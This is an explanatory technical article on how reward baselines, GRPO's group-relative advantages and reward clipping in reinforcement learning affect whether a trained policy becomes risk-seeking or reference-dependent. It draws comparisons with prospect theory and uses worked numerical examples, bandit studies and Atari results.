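# Reward baselines, advantage normalization and group-relative rewards: when training makes an agent reference-dependent

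## Reference points, risk attitudes and how a policy is trained on rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries an action, a grader returns a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the program to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Companies that build large language models use it after first training the model to imitate text. In this setting, the action is a whole response to a prompt. The grader may be a program that checks a mathematical answer, or a second model, called a reward model, that has learned to predict which responses people prefer.

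Most of these methods use the difference between the reward and some other level, rather than the raw reward. One of the best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and the company DeepSeek later used for its reasoning model R1 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response is scored by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this score as "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers".

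Group-relative rewards resemble the way an employee judges a salary by what colleagues earn. A salary of 50,000 is pleasant when everyone else in the office gets 40,000 but feels like a loss when they get 60,000. People who think in gains and losses also take different risks depending on whether they are ahead or behind, and they often gamble when they are behind. Does a model trained on group-relative rewards behave the same way? If so, it would be unwise to put it in charge of anything expensive, because it would gamble whenever a task was going badly.

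Modellers often assume that a trained model does not behave like the employee. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulated games between people and AI agents. They gave only the people a psychology of gains and losses, while the AI agents maximized expected utility. Whether that is right for a real trained model depends on the details of its training and on what one means by behaving like the employee.

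### Reference dependence in people

In expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice, a person values an option by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The outcomes are final states, such as total wealth. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) argued in *Prospect Theory* that this is a bad description of what people do, and proposed that people instead value changes from a reference point. The reference point is often what the person has now, but it can also be what they expected to get.

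The later version of the theory comes with numbers. With the reference point written out as $r$ and the outcome as $x$, the value function is

$$v(x, r) = \begin{cases} (x-r)^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge r \\ -2.25\,(r-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < r \end{cases}$$

The 0.88 and the 2.25 are median estimates from *Advances in Prospect Theory*, in which Tversky and Kahneman (1992) presented 25 graduate students with a long series of money gambles. The 2.25 measures loss aversion and means that a loss weighs a little more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. The exponent of 0.88 is less than one, which produces diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further dollar gained or lost relative to the reference point counts for less than the one before it.

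Diminishing sensitivity is what makes people gamble when they are losing. Suppose someone must choose between ending the day with $50 for certain and flipping a coin for $100 or nothing. If the reference point is zero, the sure $50 has a value of 31.3 and the coin flip has half of 57.5, or 28.8. The person takes the sure money. Now suppose the same person had been counting on $100. Nothing about the final amounts has changed, but the sure $50 has become a loss of $50, with a value of −70.4, and the coin flip has become an even chance of losing $100 or losing nothing, with a value of −64.7. The person flips the coin. (This calculation uses the value function alone. The theory also bends the probabilities, and putting that in changes neither choice.)

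The students' own answers showed the same pattern. They valued an even chance of winning $100 at a median of $36, well below its average payoff of $50, and considered an even chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $42. When the probabilities were 50% or more, all 25 tended to avoid risk with gains and take it with losses.

Loss aversion alone does not make people seek risk when every outcome is a loss, because the factor of 2.25 multiplies both options and cancels out. It makes people more cautious about gambles that could end on either side of the reference point. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the students required an even chance of winning $202. A training technique that copied loss aversion could therefore push a model in the opposite direction from one that copied diminishing sensitivity. A third ingredient, the overweighting of small probabilities, makes long shots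 attractive even when no losses are involved. The students valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, nearly three times its expected value of $5, so a preference for long shots is weak evidence of a reference point.

Better evidence comes from adding the same constant to every outcome on offer and seeing whether the choice changes, which we will call the shift test. Tversky and Kahneman ran a version of it on their students. They offered an even chance of losing $50 or winning $150, and asked how large a prize $x$ would make an even chance of losing $125 or winning $x$ just as attractive. The median answer was $301. Then they added $150 to all the fixed amounts, so that no loss was possible. If only the differences between outcomes mattered, $x$ should also have gone up by $150, to $451, but the students asked for $401. In another pair of problems the shift was $70, and the median answer was $149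 where a person indifferent to the shift would have said $182. Once the losses were removed, the students stopped demanding extra compensation for them. Tversky and Kahneman thought the general asymmetry between gains and losses was far too extreme for differences in people's wealth to explain.

A related idea from political science is gambling for resurrection, in which someone who expects to lose everything otherwise takes a long shot. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) studied this in heads of state who intervene abroad. The cause need not be psychological. In the model in *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008), leaders care only about staying in office and have no feelings about risk itself. But their chance of keeping a majority climbs steeply over a middling range of war outcomes, so a leader whose war is going badly has a lot to gain from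 a good surprise and little left to lose from a bad one. The result is an S-shaped curve, with leaders risk-seeking at the bad end and risk-averse at the good end. It closely resembles the one Kahneman and Tversky found in people, but comes entirely from the rule for removing leaders.

### How a policy learns from rewards

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model is a policy: given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word-piece (a token), and so, by multiplication, to every possible response. A policy gradient method improves the policy by repeating a short cycle. The software samples a response from the current policy and gives it a score based on its reward. If the score is positive, it changes the model's parameters a little so that this response becomes more likely. If the score is negative, it makes the response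 less likely. For one sampled response the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \,\big(r(o) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $q$ for the prompt, $o$ for the sampled response and $r(o)$ for its reward. The probability of that response under the current policy is $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$, and the gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that probability fastest. The step size $\eta$ is a small positive number. The baseline $b$ is a number subtracted from the reward before the reward is used as a score.

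With a baseline of 5, a response that earns 7 gets an upward push of 2, and a response that earns 3 gets a downward push of 2. Without a baseline, both would get an upward push, and the better response would get a larger one. People usually include a baseline to make learning less noisy, and a baseline of the right kind doesn't change the average update.

The score that remains after the subtraction and any rescaling is called the advantage. It is an estimate of the exact advantage, which Bereket and Leskovec (2025) define in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* as the expected reward after taking a particular action minus the expected reward when the policy chooses the action. They describe the whole procedure as making actions with above-average expected reward more likely and actions with below-average expected reward less likely.

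Someone has to supply the average. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second neural network to predict it, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO came about as a way to save the memory and computation. For each prompt, the current policy produces a group of $G$ responses (64 per question in the original experiments on school and competition mathematics), and the group's own average reward serves as the baseline. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a set of numbers spreads around its average. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

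$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and every token in the response gets the same $A_i$. Bereket and Leskovec point out that this amounts to treating the whole response as one action, so a one-off choice between gambles is a fair miniature of the method.

Suppose a group of eight responses has rewards 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The normalized advantages are −1.5 for the worst response, −0.5 for each 4, 0 for each 5, and 1 and 2 for the best two. The responses with a reward of 5 get no reinforcement, even though their reward is positive.

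This formula has a comparison level, as the employee does. The group mean estimates the expected outcome, which is one of the reference points that Waldner and colleagues discuss for human players. But within any one group, the advantage is linear in the reward, so a response one point below the mean loses as much as a response one point above it gains, and the second point counts the same as the first. The formula, at least as written, therefore lacks both loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity. The divisor complicates matters because it depends on the rewards themselves and differs from group to group.

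(GRPO also uses something called a reference model, an earlier copy of the policy, and penalizes the new policy for drifting away from it. It has nothing to do with reference points in the sense of prospect theory.)

### Three options and three questions

A single made-up choice will serve to compare one training device with another. It has three options.

| Option | Outcomes | Average | Chance of beating a sure 1 |
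|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 for certain | 1 | – |
| Disaster | 90% chance of 2, 10% chance of −100 | −8.2 | 90% |
| Jackpot | 90% chance of 0, 10% chance of 100 | 10 | 10% |

A policy that maximizes average reward takes the jackpot option if it can, and prefers the safe option to the disaster option. The rewards are chosen so that the disaster option beats the safe one nine times out of ten but is much worse on average, while the jackpot option loses to the safe one nine times out of ten but is much better on average. Any technique that shrinks large rewards, or that tracks how often an option wins but neglects by how much, is liable to get both comparisons wrong.

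The example also shows that the sign of an advantage is weak evidence that a policy's choices depend on a reference point. Suppose a policy picks between the safe option and the disaster option with equal probability. Its average reward is −3.6, so the safe option has an exact advantage of +4.6. If the alternative is the jackpot option, the average is 5.5 and the same sure 1 has an advantage of −4.5. The sure 1 counts as a gain in the first case and a loss in the second, just as the 50,000 salary did. Yet both updates move the policy towards the option with the higher average, as ordinary maximization of expected reward requires.

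So it is worth asking three separate things about any device.

1. Does it change the policy that training settles on? Some devices only make learning faster or less noisy, and the policy arrives at the same place.
2. Does the resulting choice depend on where the outcomes lie relative to a reference point, or only on how spread out they are? This is where the shift test comes in. Subtract 50 from everything in the table and the safe option becomes a sure −49, while the averages of the disaster and jackpot options become −58.2 and −40. The ranking by average stays as it was.
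3. Does the finished model respond to being ahead or behind when someone uses it?

If a device doesn't change the settled policy, any resemblance to the employee is spurious, even if negative numbers appear in the calculation. If it changes the policy, but shifting all the rewards by the same amount doesn't change the choice, the device has given the policy a risk attitude. For example, a policy that takes the safe option over the jackpot option at every level of reward is risk-averse. The settled policy is reference-dependent only if the device changes it and the choice also changes with the shift, as when a policy takes the sure thing while all the outcomes are high but gambles when they are all low.

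The shift test is not fully conclusive, because a smoothly curved utility for total wealth, with no reference point, can also make choices change when every outcome shifts. This hardly mattered for the students, since $70 or $150 is small compared with a person's lifetime wealth. For a training device, one also has to look at the formula and find the level that serves as the reference point.

Whether a model is reference-dependent after training is a separate question. In use, the model answers each prompt once, usually with no comparison group or baseline, and its parameters no longer change. It can be ahead or behind only if the prompt describes such a situation, for instance a trading account that is down 40% with a day to go. A model that gambles in such situations might have learned to do so during training on rewards, or equally from the human writing it learned to imitate beforehand,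 in which people who are behind often gamble. A training device could also make the model reference-dependent on the training problems but nowhere else.

### When every reward moves together

When the baseline is the group mean, adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every response in a group doesn't change the advantages. The mean also rises by $c$, so each difference $r_i - \mathrm{mean}$ stays the same, and the standard deviation stays the same because the rewards are as far apart as before. *MO-GRPO* (2025) gives a short proof, which also covers multiplying all the rewards by a positive number. *ViRA* (2026) states the stronger result that each prompt's group can have its own constant, so one prompt's rewards can drop by 1,000 while another's rise by 1,000 without changing the advantages on either.

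If we subtract 100 from every reward in the group of eight above, the rewards run from −98 to −91, and the response at −91 still gets an advantage of 2. *OR Else* (2026) notes that programmers in practice add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, multiplying the rewards changes the advantages slightly, but shifting them still has no effect. The shift doesn't change the penalty for drifting from the reference model either, because GRPO keeps that penalty out of the reward. With the same sampled responses, the whole update is identical.

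In the extreme case, all the responses in a group earn the same reward. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) starts from groups in which every answer is correct, so the spread in rewards is zero and the policy learns nothing useful from comparing the answers. A group in which every answer is wrong gives the same result, although the employee would notice the difference between a day when everything worked and a day when nothing did.

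There is a decent argument for training that ignores whether a reward is positive or negative. *DeepSeekMath* notes that reward models usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same question. A comparison establishes which response is better, and perhaps by how much, but it leaves the zero of the scale arbitrary. A reward of −3 from such a model is therefore not a loss in any meaningful sense, and there is no reason for a training method to treat it as one.

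Subtracting the group mean from rewards therefore does not, by itself, distinguish a losing situation from a winning one. If two prompts differ only in that every outcome in one is worth 50 points less, the method gives the model no reason to take more risks in that one. Any difference in behaviour must come from something else, such as habits the model already had or rewards that differ between the prompts by more than a constant. For example, suppose a model plays a game in which the only reward is 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and the prompt shows the score. When the model trails badly near the end, cautious moves almost always earn 0 and wild ones occasionally earn 1, so the wild ones get the positive advantages. The model will learn to gamble when it is behind, for the same reason as the leaders in Goemans and Fey's model, and it would learn the same thing from a method that did not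 use a group mean.

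## Subtracting a baseline from the reward

Whether a trainer subtracts the group mean from each reward, a fixed number or nothing, the policy is pushed in the same direction on average. The proof is short, but it needs more than the fact that GRPO's update stays the same when every reward in a group shifts by the same amount.

### Why the baseline cancels

Take a single prompt $q$ and average the update over every response the policy might produce. Leaving out the step size, the average is

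$$\sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\,\big(r(o) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$$

The baseline's contribution is $-b$ times the sum of $\pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. The gradient of a logarithm, $\nabla \log \pi$, equals $\nabla \pi / \pi$, so the probability in front cancels the one underneath:

$$\sum_o \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \sum_o \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \sum_o \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

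The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and the baseline adds nothing to the average update. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) gives a short version of this proof for language models. The proof holds for each prompt separately, so the trainer can use a high baseline for easy prompts and a low one for hard prompts without changing the average update on either.

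To check this with the safe and disaster options, suppose the policy picks each with probability one half and has a single parameter, the log-odds of picking the safe option. The gradient $\nabla \log \pi$ is then +0.5 when it picks the safe option and −0.5 when it picks the disaster option. The table shows the push towards the safe option with a baseline of −3.6, which is the policy's own average reward, and with a baseline of 10, which is higher than any possible outcome.

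| Sampled outcome | Chance | Push with baseline −3.6 | Push with baseline 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option pays 1 | 50% | +2.3 | −4.5 |
| Disaster option pays 2 | 45% | −2.8 | +4.0 |
| Disaster option pays −100 | 5% | +48.2 | +55.0 |
| Average | | +2.3 | +2.3 |

With a baseline of 10, the guaranteed reward of 1 counts as a loss of 9, so each time the policy picks the safe option, it becomes less likely to pick it again. But the disaster option also counts as a loss every time, and its average loss is larger, so on average the policy moves towards the safe option just as fast as before. Only the noise changes, with the variance of the update rising from about 117 with the first baseline to about 163 with the second.

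The average push is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (1 - (-8.2)) = 2.3$, so the two options affect it only through their average rewards. It would be the same if the disaster option were replaced with a certain reward of −8.2. The average update therefore doesn't depend on a reference point, or on how risky an option is for a given average reward.

### When the baseline includes the response itself

The proof needs a condition, which *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) states exactly: given the prompt, the baseline must be independent of the sampled response. The group mean breaks this condition, because the reward of each response goes into the mean that the trainer then subtracts from it. An obvious repair is to compare each response with the average of the *other* responses in the group. This is the leave-one-out baseline, known as RLOO, which *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025)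 writes as

$$b_i^{\text{RLOO}} = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

The repair turns out to matter very little. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a one-line proof. The rewards in the group add up to $r_i + (G-1)\,b_i^{\text{RLOO}}$. Dividing by $G$ gives the group mean, $b_{\text{group}}$, and subtracting that from $r_i$ gives

$$r_i - b_{\text{group}} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\big(r_i - b_i^{\text{RLOO}}\big)$$

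In the earlier group of eight, the best response earned 9 and the other seven averaged 4.43, so its leave-one-out advantage is 4.57. Subtracting the group mean of 5 instead gives 4, which is seven eighths as large. Every other advantage in the group shrinks by the same factor. With 64 responses, the reduction is under 2%, and a slightly larger step size makes up for it. The average update has the same direction as with the leave-one-out baseline. Bay and Yearick conclude that GRPO's division by the standard deviation is the only step that changes what the policy is optimized for.

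Other violations are worse. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* warns that a baseline which depends on the response can make the policy settle on something suboptimal, and it is easy to build an example. Suppose the trainer subtracts 10 whenever the policy picks the safe option and nothing when it picks the disaster option. The average scores are then −9 and −8.2, and the policy drifts towards the disaster option. (The proof also assumes that a response's reward does not depend on the rest of its group, which is false if the trainer rewards responses by rank.)

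### A number the model never receives

A language model never receives its baseline, even in training, because the software computes it only after the responses are finished. The model therefore can't act on the baseline the way an employee can act on knowing what colleagues earn. The frozen policy $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ doesn't take the baseline as an input either. If two training runs happened to end with the same parameters, the two models would behave identically, even if one run had used a baseline of −1,000 and the other the group mean.

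However, the model might be able to compute something like the baseline on its own. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* estimates the expected reward from the internal states of the model being trained, which only makes sense if those states carry some information about how well the model is likely to do. So a model could, in principle, take more risks on prompts where its internal states predict a low reward. But subtracting the baseline doesn't push the model to do this, because the cancellation proof still applies.

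*Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world* (DellaVigna and LiCalzi, 2001) models an agent that does consult its comparison level. The agent repeatedly picks the lottery most likely to reach a target. The target is centred on a reference point, the average of all past payoffs, which moves with experience much as a running baseline does. The agent avoids risk when the lotteries are better than the reference point on average and seeks it when they are worse. In the long run, it still picks the lottery with the highest average payoff, because the reference point settles at the right level. This result assumes symmetric payoffs, so it does not cover the disaster and jackpot options. If all the lotteries suddenly became worse by the same amount, the agent would seek risk until the reference point caught up. A frozen policy trained with the same running average as its baseline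 would lack this mechanism, because it does not consult the baseline when choosing.

### What the baseline does change

The proof is about averages, but a training run is a single sequence of random samples in which early updates determine what the policy samples later. The traditional view was that the baseline affects this sequence only by reducing noise. The baseline that reduces noise the most is an average of the rewards that gives more weight to responses with larger gradients. *The Optimal Token Baseline* derives this baseline for language models.

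Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, found that a baseline's effect on noise only partly explains its effect on training. They compared baselines equally far above and below the least noisy one. The variance of the update is a quadratic function of the baseline, so both give exactly the same variance, and any difference between them in training must come from something else.

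They tested this on a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between a few actions and has to discover their payoffs. The three actions had fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting policy picked the best action less than 1% of the time and the worst about 88% of the time. With the baseline half a point above the least noisy value, all 15 runs ended at the best action. With the baseline half a point below, the policies settled quickly, some of them on the action worth 0.7. A few runs with the least noisy baseline also failed to reach the best action. Runs that used the policy's average reward as the baseline were slower, but all of them ended at the best action.

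If the baseline is very low, nearly every reward is above it, so whatever action the policy takes becomes more likely. The policy then repeats that action, which makes it more likely still. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. With a high baseline, nearly every reward is below it, so the policy moves away from whatever it has just done. This slows learning but makes the policy less likely to get stuck. In a second problem, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, subtracting the baseline gave even the action with reward 0 a positive score. Out of 100 runs, 5% got stuck on that action at the smallest of three step sizes and 22% at the largest.

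A policy whose rewards all fall below the baseline keeps trying new actions, while one whose rewards all exceed it repeats the same action. This looks a bit like the psychology of gains and losses, but the rewards in these problems were fixed, so no action was riskier than another. A high baseline would push a policy away from a gamble it had just tried as readily as from a sure thing.

The experiments mostly used natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update according to how much it would change the policy's probabilities. In a bandit, this means dividing the score of the sampled action by that action's probability. Chung and colleagues proved that this method can get stuck permanently, but that with two actions the ordinary policy gradient converges to the better one whatever the baseline. Convergence can still be so slow that a run with a low baseline stays near the wrong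 action until the experiment ends.

Whether a higher baseline helps can depend on the policy gradient method. Chung and colleagues also tested a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms in which the best goal is in the furthest room. With natural policy gradient, the agent with the lowest baseline did not reach any goal in time, and higher baselines did better. With the ordinary policy gradient, the difference was small. When they scaled the changes in the baseline to make the difference visible, higher baselines did worse.

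### How fast a policy commits

Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, explained the trap with a quantity called the committal rate. Suppose that, by bad luck, the policy samples the same action $a$ at every step. How quickly does the probability of everything else shrink? The committal rate is the largest power $\alpha$ for which

$$t^{\alpha}\,\big(1 - \pi_t(a)\big)$$

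stays bounded as the number of steps $t$ grows. The dividing line is a rate of 1. Suppose the chance of trying something else starts at one half and halves at every step. The chance of never trying anything else is then $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac34 \times \tfrac78 \times \dots$, which comes to about 29%. If instead that chance goes $\tfrac12, \tfrac13, \tfrac14$ and so on, the product $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac34 \times \dots$ falls to zero, and the policy is certain to try something else eventually.

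Natural policy gradient without a baseline exceeds this limit when all the rewards are positive. Repeating one action makes the probability of all the others shrink exponentially, so the committal rate is infinite and the policy has a real chance of getting trapped. Subtracting the policy's average reward lowers the rate to exactly 1. When the policy picks $a$ almost all the time, its average reward is close to the reward of $a$, so the advantage of $a$ is close to zero and repeating it changes the policy very little. Mei and colleagues proved that with this baseline the policy converges to the best action with probability one, and its shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The variance of the update is unbounded with or without the baseline, so lower variance can't explain the convergence.

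The policy can take a very long time to converge. In one simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the best action was worth about 0.97 and the second best about 0.95. The policy started with 88% of its probability on the second best action and stayed near it for about 8 million steps before moving to the best one.

Later work has made the baseline look less essential. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved that the ordinary policy gradient converges to the best action in a bandit with a constant step size. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended this to any constant step size, with no baseline. The ordinary update contains a factor of one minus the probability of the sampled action, so it slows down as the policy becomes certain. Natural policy gradient's rescaling removes this slowdown. The trap that Chung and Mei described therefore affects natural policy gradient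 and similarly aggressive methods, while ordinary policy gradient still risks slow progress.

In work on language models, *CoRPO* (2025) cites this theory as evidence that baselines mainly control how aggressive updates are. This is plausible, but the theorems cover natural policy gradient with a separate parameter for every action, while GRPO takes an ordinary gradient through a network whose parameters are shared across responses. *CoRPO* also raises the concern that, with graded rewards, an incorrect answer can get a positive advantage by being better than the other incorrect answers in its group. The cancellation proof shows that this doesn't harm the average update, but it could matter in a single run if the policy settles on a mediocre answer before it produces a good one.

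### Risk aversion that comes from learning alone

A learner can look risk-averse without disliking risk. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one. Learners repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't. If an option disappoints early on, the learner stops trying it and never finds out that it was just bad luck. The learner keeps choosing an option that starts with good luck, and so soon finds out how good it really is. Learners therefore correct their overestimates but not their underestimates, which biases them most against risky options because those produce more bad luck.

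Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002), in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, showed the effect in simulated bees. They were trying to explain an experiment in which real bumblebees chose between blue flowers, which always held 2 µl of sugar solution, and yellow flowers, a third of which held 6 µl while the rest were empty. The average was the same, but about 85% of visits were to the blue flowers. The usual explanation is that each extra drop is worth less to the bee than the last. Niv and colleagues left this out by giving their bees a small neural network that valued nectar in strict proportion to its amount. They evolved these bees for 500 generations, selecting for collecting as much nectar as possible.

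The simulated bees preferred the constant flowers anyway, even when they had evolved in a world where every flower of a given colour held the same amount, and so had never encountered risk. They had evolved to learn so fast that each visit moved a bee's estimate about 80% of the way towards what it had just found. A bee that expects 0.5 µl and lands on an empty flower therefore lowers its estimate to 0.1 µl, goes back to the reliable colour, and doesn't get a chance to correct the mistake. Niv and colleagues also proved that the preference weakens with slower learning but never quite disappears. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, however, describes the evidence from people as mixed.

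*Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) studies a widely used algorithm that keeps a running average of each option's rewards, usually picks the option with the highest average, and occasionally picks one at random. When the choice is between a sure 0 and an even chance of 1 or −1, the probability that the algorithm picks the sure option approaches 100%. Adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change this result, so by the shift test the preference is a risk attitude and not reference dependence. The preference even appears for a while when the risky option is better on average. Haupt and Narayanan removed it from the algorithm's long-run choices in two ways, by giving more weight to payoffs from options the algorithm had been unlikely to pick, and by making it optimistic about options it had rarely tried.

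Policy gradient methods lower the probability of a disappointing option but do not drop it entirely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the theory of the hot stove effect to learners that behave this way. But those learners, like the bees, estimate what each option is worth, and an ordinary policy gradient doesn't need such estimates. If two options have the same average reward and the baseline equals that average, the next parameter update averages zero whether the last draw was good or bad, so the effect of good luck is no more likely to be undone than the effect of bad luck.

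A small calculation supports this. A policy starts out equally likely to pick a sure 0 or a gamble with an even chance of 1 or −1. After two large steps (a step size of 2 on the log-odds) with a baseline of 0, its average probability of picking the sure 0 goes from 50% to 49.7%, so if anything it shifts very slightly towards the gamble. The theorem in *Small steps no more* doesn't apply here, because it assumes that no two actions have the same average reward.

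### Freezing a policy too early

Companies do not train language models forever, so bad luck during training could have a lasting effect, as the jackpot option shows. Suppose a policy starts by picking it 1% of the time and the safe option otherwise, with the group mean as the baseline and no division by the spread. On average, one response in a thousand will then earn 100. If the policy's probabilities stayed the same, about 37% of runs would go through 1,000 responses without a jackpot. In those runs, the jackpot option has given a reward of 0 every time, less than the safe option, so the trainer has pushed the policy away from it. Each failure makes the next attempt less likely, so the true share of such runs is somewhat higher. This is the hot stove effect, but it comes from the lopsided odds rather than from risk itself.

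The disaster option produces the opposite error. Until the first −100 occurs, it beats the safe option every time, so the policy picks it more and more often. That makes a −100 likely to occur soon, but if training stops first, the finished model will prefer a very bad gamble. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) found the same pattern in a general theory of learning from experience: learners tend to avoid risk when the payoffs are symmetric, but can learn to seek it when the rare outcomes are bad.

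More training would correct both errors in principle, but in practice the policy may have stopped changing. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) discusses a common pattern in language model training, in which the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are, falls quickly and performance then levels off. It also proves that the size of the average update can't exceed twice the entropy. A policy that has become nearly certain of the safe option therefore learns almost nothing more on average, whether or not that choice is right.

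In at least one reported case, a trained agent had a risk attitude that was not intended. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained five agents, each with a different intended risk attitude, to choose between a certain and a risky option. The agent meant to be risk-neutral came out slightly risk-averse. The researchers believed this was due to random exploration during training, but they did not present that explanation as a tested result.

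When the baseline is the group mean, an accident of this kind can't make the policy reference-dependent. Even the unlucky runs pass the shift test unchanged, so the policy would avoid the jackpot option just as much at any level of reward. Longer training with more varied sampling should also make this avoidance fade, whereas a risk attitude that the training method itself rewards would grow stronger.

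## Clipping rewards and adding a constant to them

A baseline changes only the score an action receives, and its effect cancels out of the average update. But if the trainer replaces every reward $r$ with some function $f(r)$, the policy learns to maximize the average of $f(r)$, and subtracting a baseline afterwards doesn't restore the original rewards. Clipping, which cuts large rewards down to a fixed limit, makes the policy reference-dependent. Adding a constant at every step can also reverse the policy's choices, but it does so by raising or lowering the value of long episodes.

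### Why the Atari agents clipped their rewards

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced DQN, an agent that learned seven Atari video games with the same network design and settings for each. DQN uses a neural network to estimate how much reward will follow from each available move, and it usually makes the move with the highest estimate. It does not use a policy gradient. After each move, the training software compares the estimate with a target, which is the reward received plus the network's estimate for the next situation, and adjusts the network in proportion to the difference.

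The errors grow with the size of the rewards. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600, so a step size that suits one game works badly in the other. The DQN researchers therefore set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. They acknowledged that this could hurt the agent's performance, because it could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. Later versions clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which gives the same result when scores are whole numbers.

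### A reference point at zero

As a formula, clipping replaces the reward with

$$f(r) = \max(-1, \min(1, r))$$

Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1 resembles applying prospect theory's value function with the reference point fixed at zero. Rewards count in full within that range, but any further gain or loss beyond it adds nothing, which is an extreme form of diminishing sensitivity. Clipping doesn't produce loss aversion, because a loss of 1 weighs as much as a gain of 1.

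Suppose a policy must choose between a sure −1 and an even chance of −3 or 0. The gamble is worse on average, at −1.5. If rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, the −3 becomes −1, so the gamble averages −0.5 and the trained policy takes it. Now add 3 to every outcome before clipping, which makes the choice a sure 2 or an even chance of 0 or 3. The gamble is still worse by half a point, but after clipping the sure option is worth 1 and the gamble 0.5, so the policy takes the sure option. This is true reference dependence, because the shift changes the choice and the formula contains the level at which gains turn into losses.

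The result is even worse in the running example. The table shows each option's average reward after clipping, first with the original rewards and then with a constant subtracted from all of them.

| Subtracted from every outcome | Safe | Disaster | Jackpot | Policy picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Safe |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | Disaster |
| 50 | −1 | −1 | −0.8 | Jackpot |

The jackpot option has the highest original average in every row. Subtracting 1 from every reward is enough to make the policy choose the disaster option, because a loss of 101 counts the same as a loss of 1 after clipping.

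Clipping applies to each reward separately and ignores the running total, so it does not reproduce the gambler who takes more risks on a bad day. An agent that is 500 points behind values the next reward just as an agent 500 points ahead does. Being behind does not in itself make an agent gamble, but it does gamble when the rewards at stake in the next move are losses. Because each reward is clipped separately, 100 points count as 1 if received all at once and as 100 if received one at a time.

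The order of clipping and subtracting the baseline also matters. If the trainer subtracts the group mean first and then clips the advantage, the clipping limits move with the group mean, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. The policy can still go wrong, however. Suppose it chooses between the safe and disaster options and takes the disaster option with a small probability $q$. In a large group the mean reward is $1 - 9.2q$, so the safe option has an advantage of $9.2q$, while the disaster option's clipped advantage averages 0.8. These are equal when $q$ is about 0.087, so the policy settles on taking the disaster option about 9% of the time, whatever constant is added to the rewards.

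### What clipping did to the games

Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, compared agents trained on clipped rewards with agents trained on the real scores. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost 100 or more, by their figures, but clipping reduced both to a reward of 1, and the clipped agent pursued ghosts no more than pellets. The agent trained on real scores learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Bowling, where a strike earns the same clipped reward as hitting a single pin.

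In Time Pilot, clipping helped. The agent trained on real scores learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The agent trained on clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attributed the result partly to both agents considering only the next dozen or so seconds of play, because their discount factor of 0.99 made a reward count 1% less for each step of delay.

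Asterix contains something close to the disaster option. Its score counter has six digits and resets at a million, which gives the agent a reward of −1,000,000. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) note in *Return-based Scaling* that the ideal policy is to stop scoring just before the reset. Clipping changes the reward for the reset to −1, which the next successful move would offset, so an agent trained on clipped rewards has no reason to stop.

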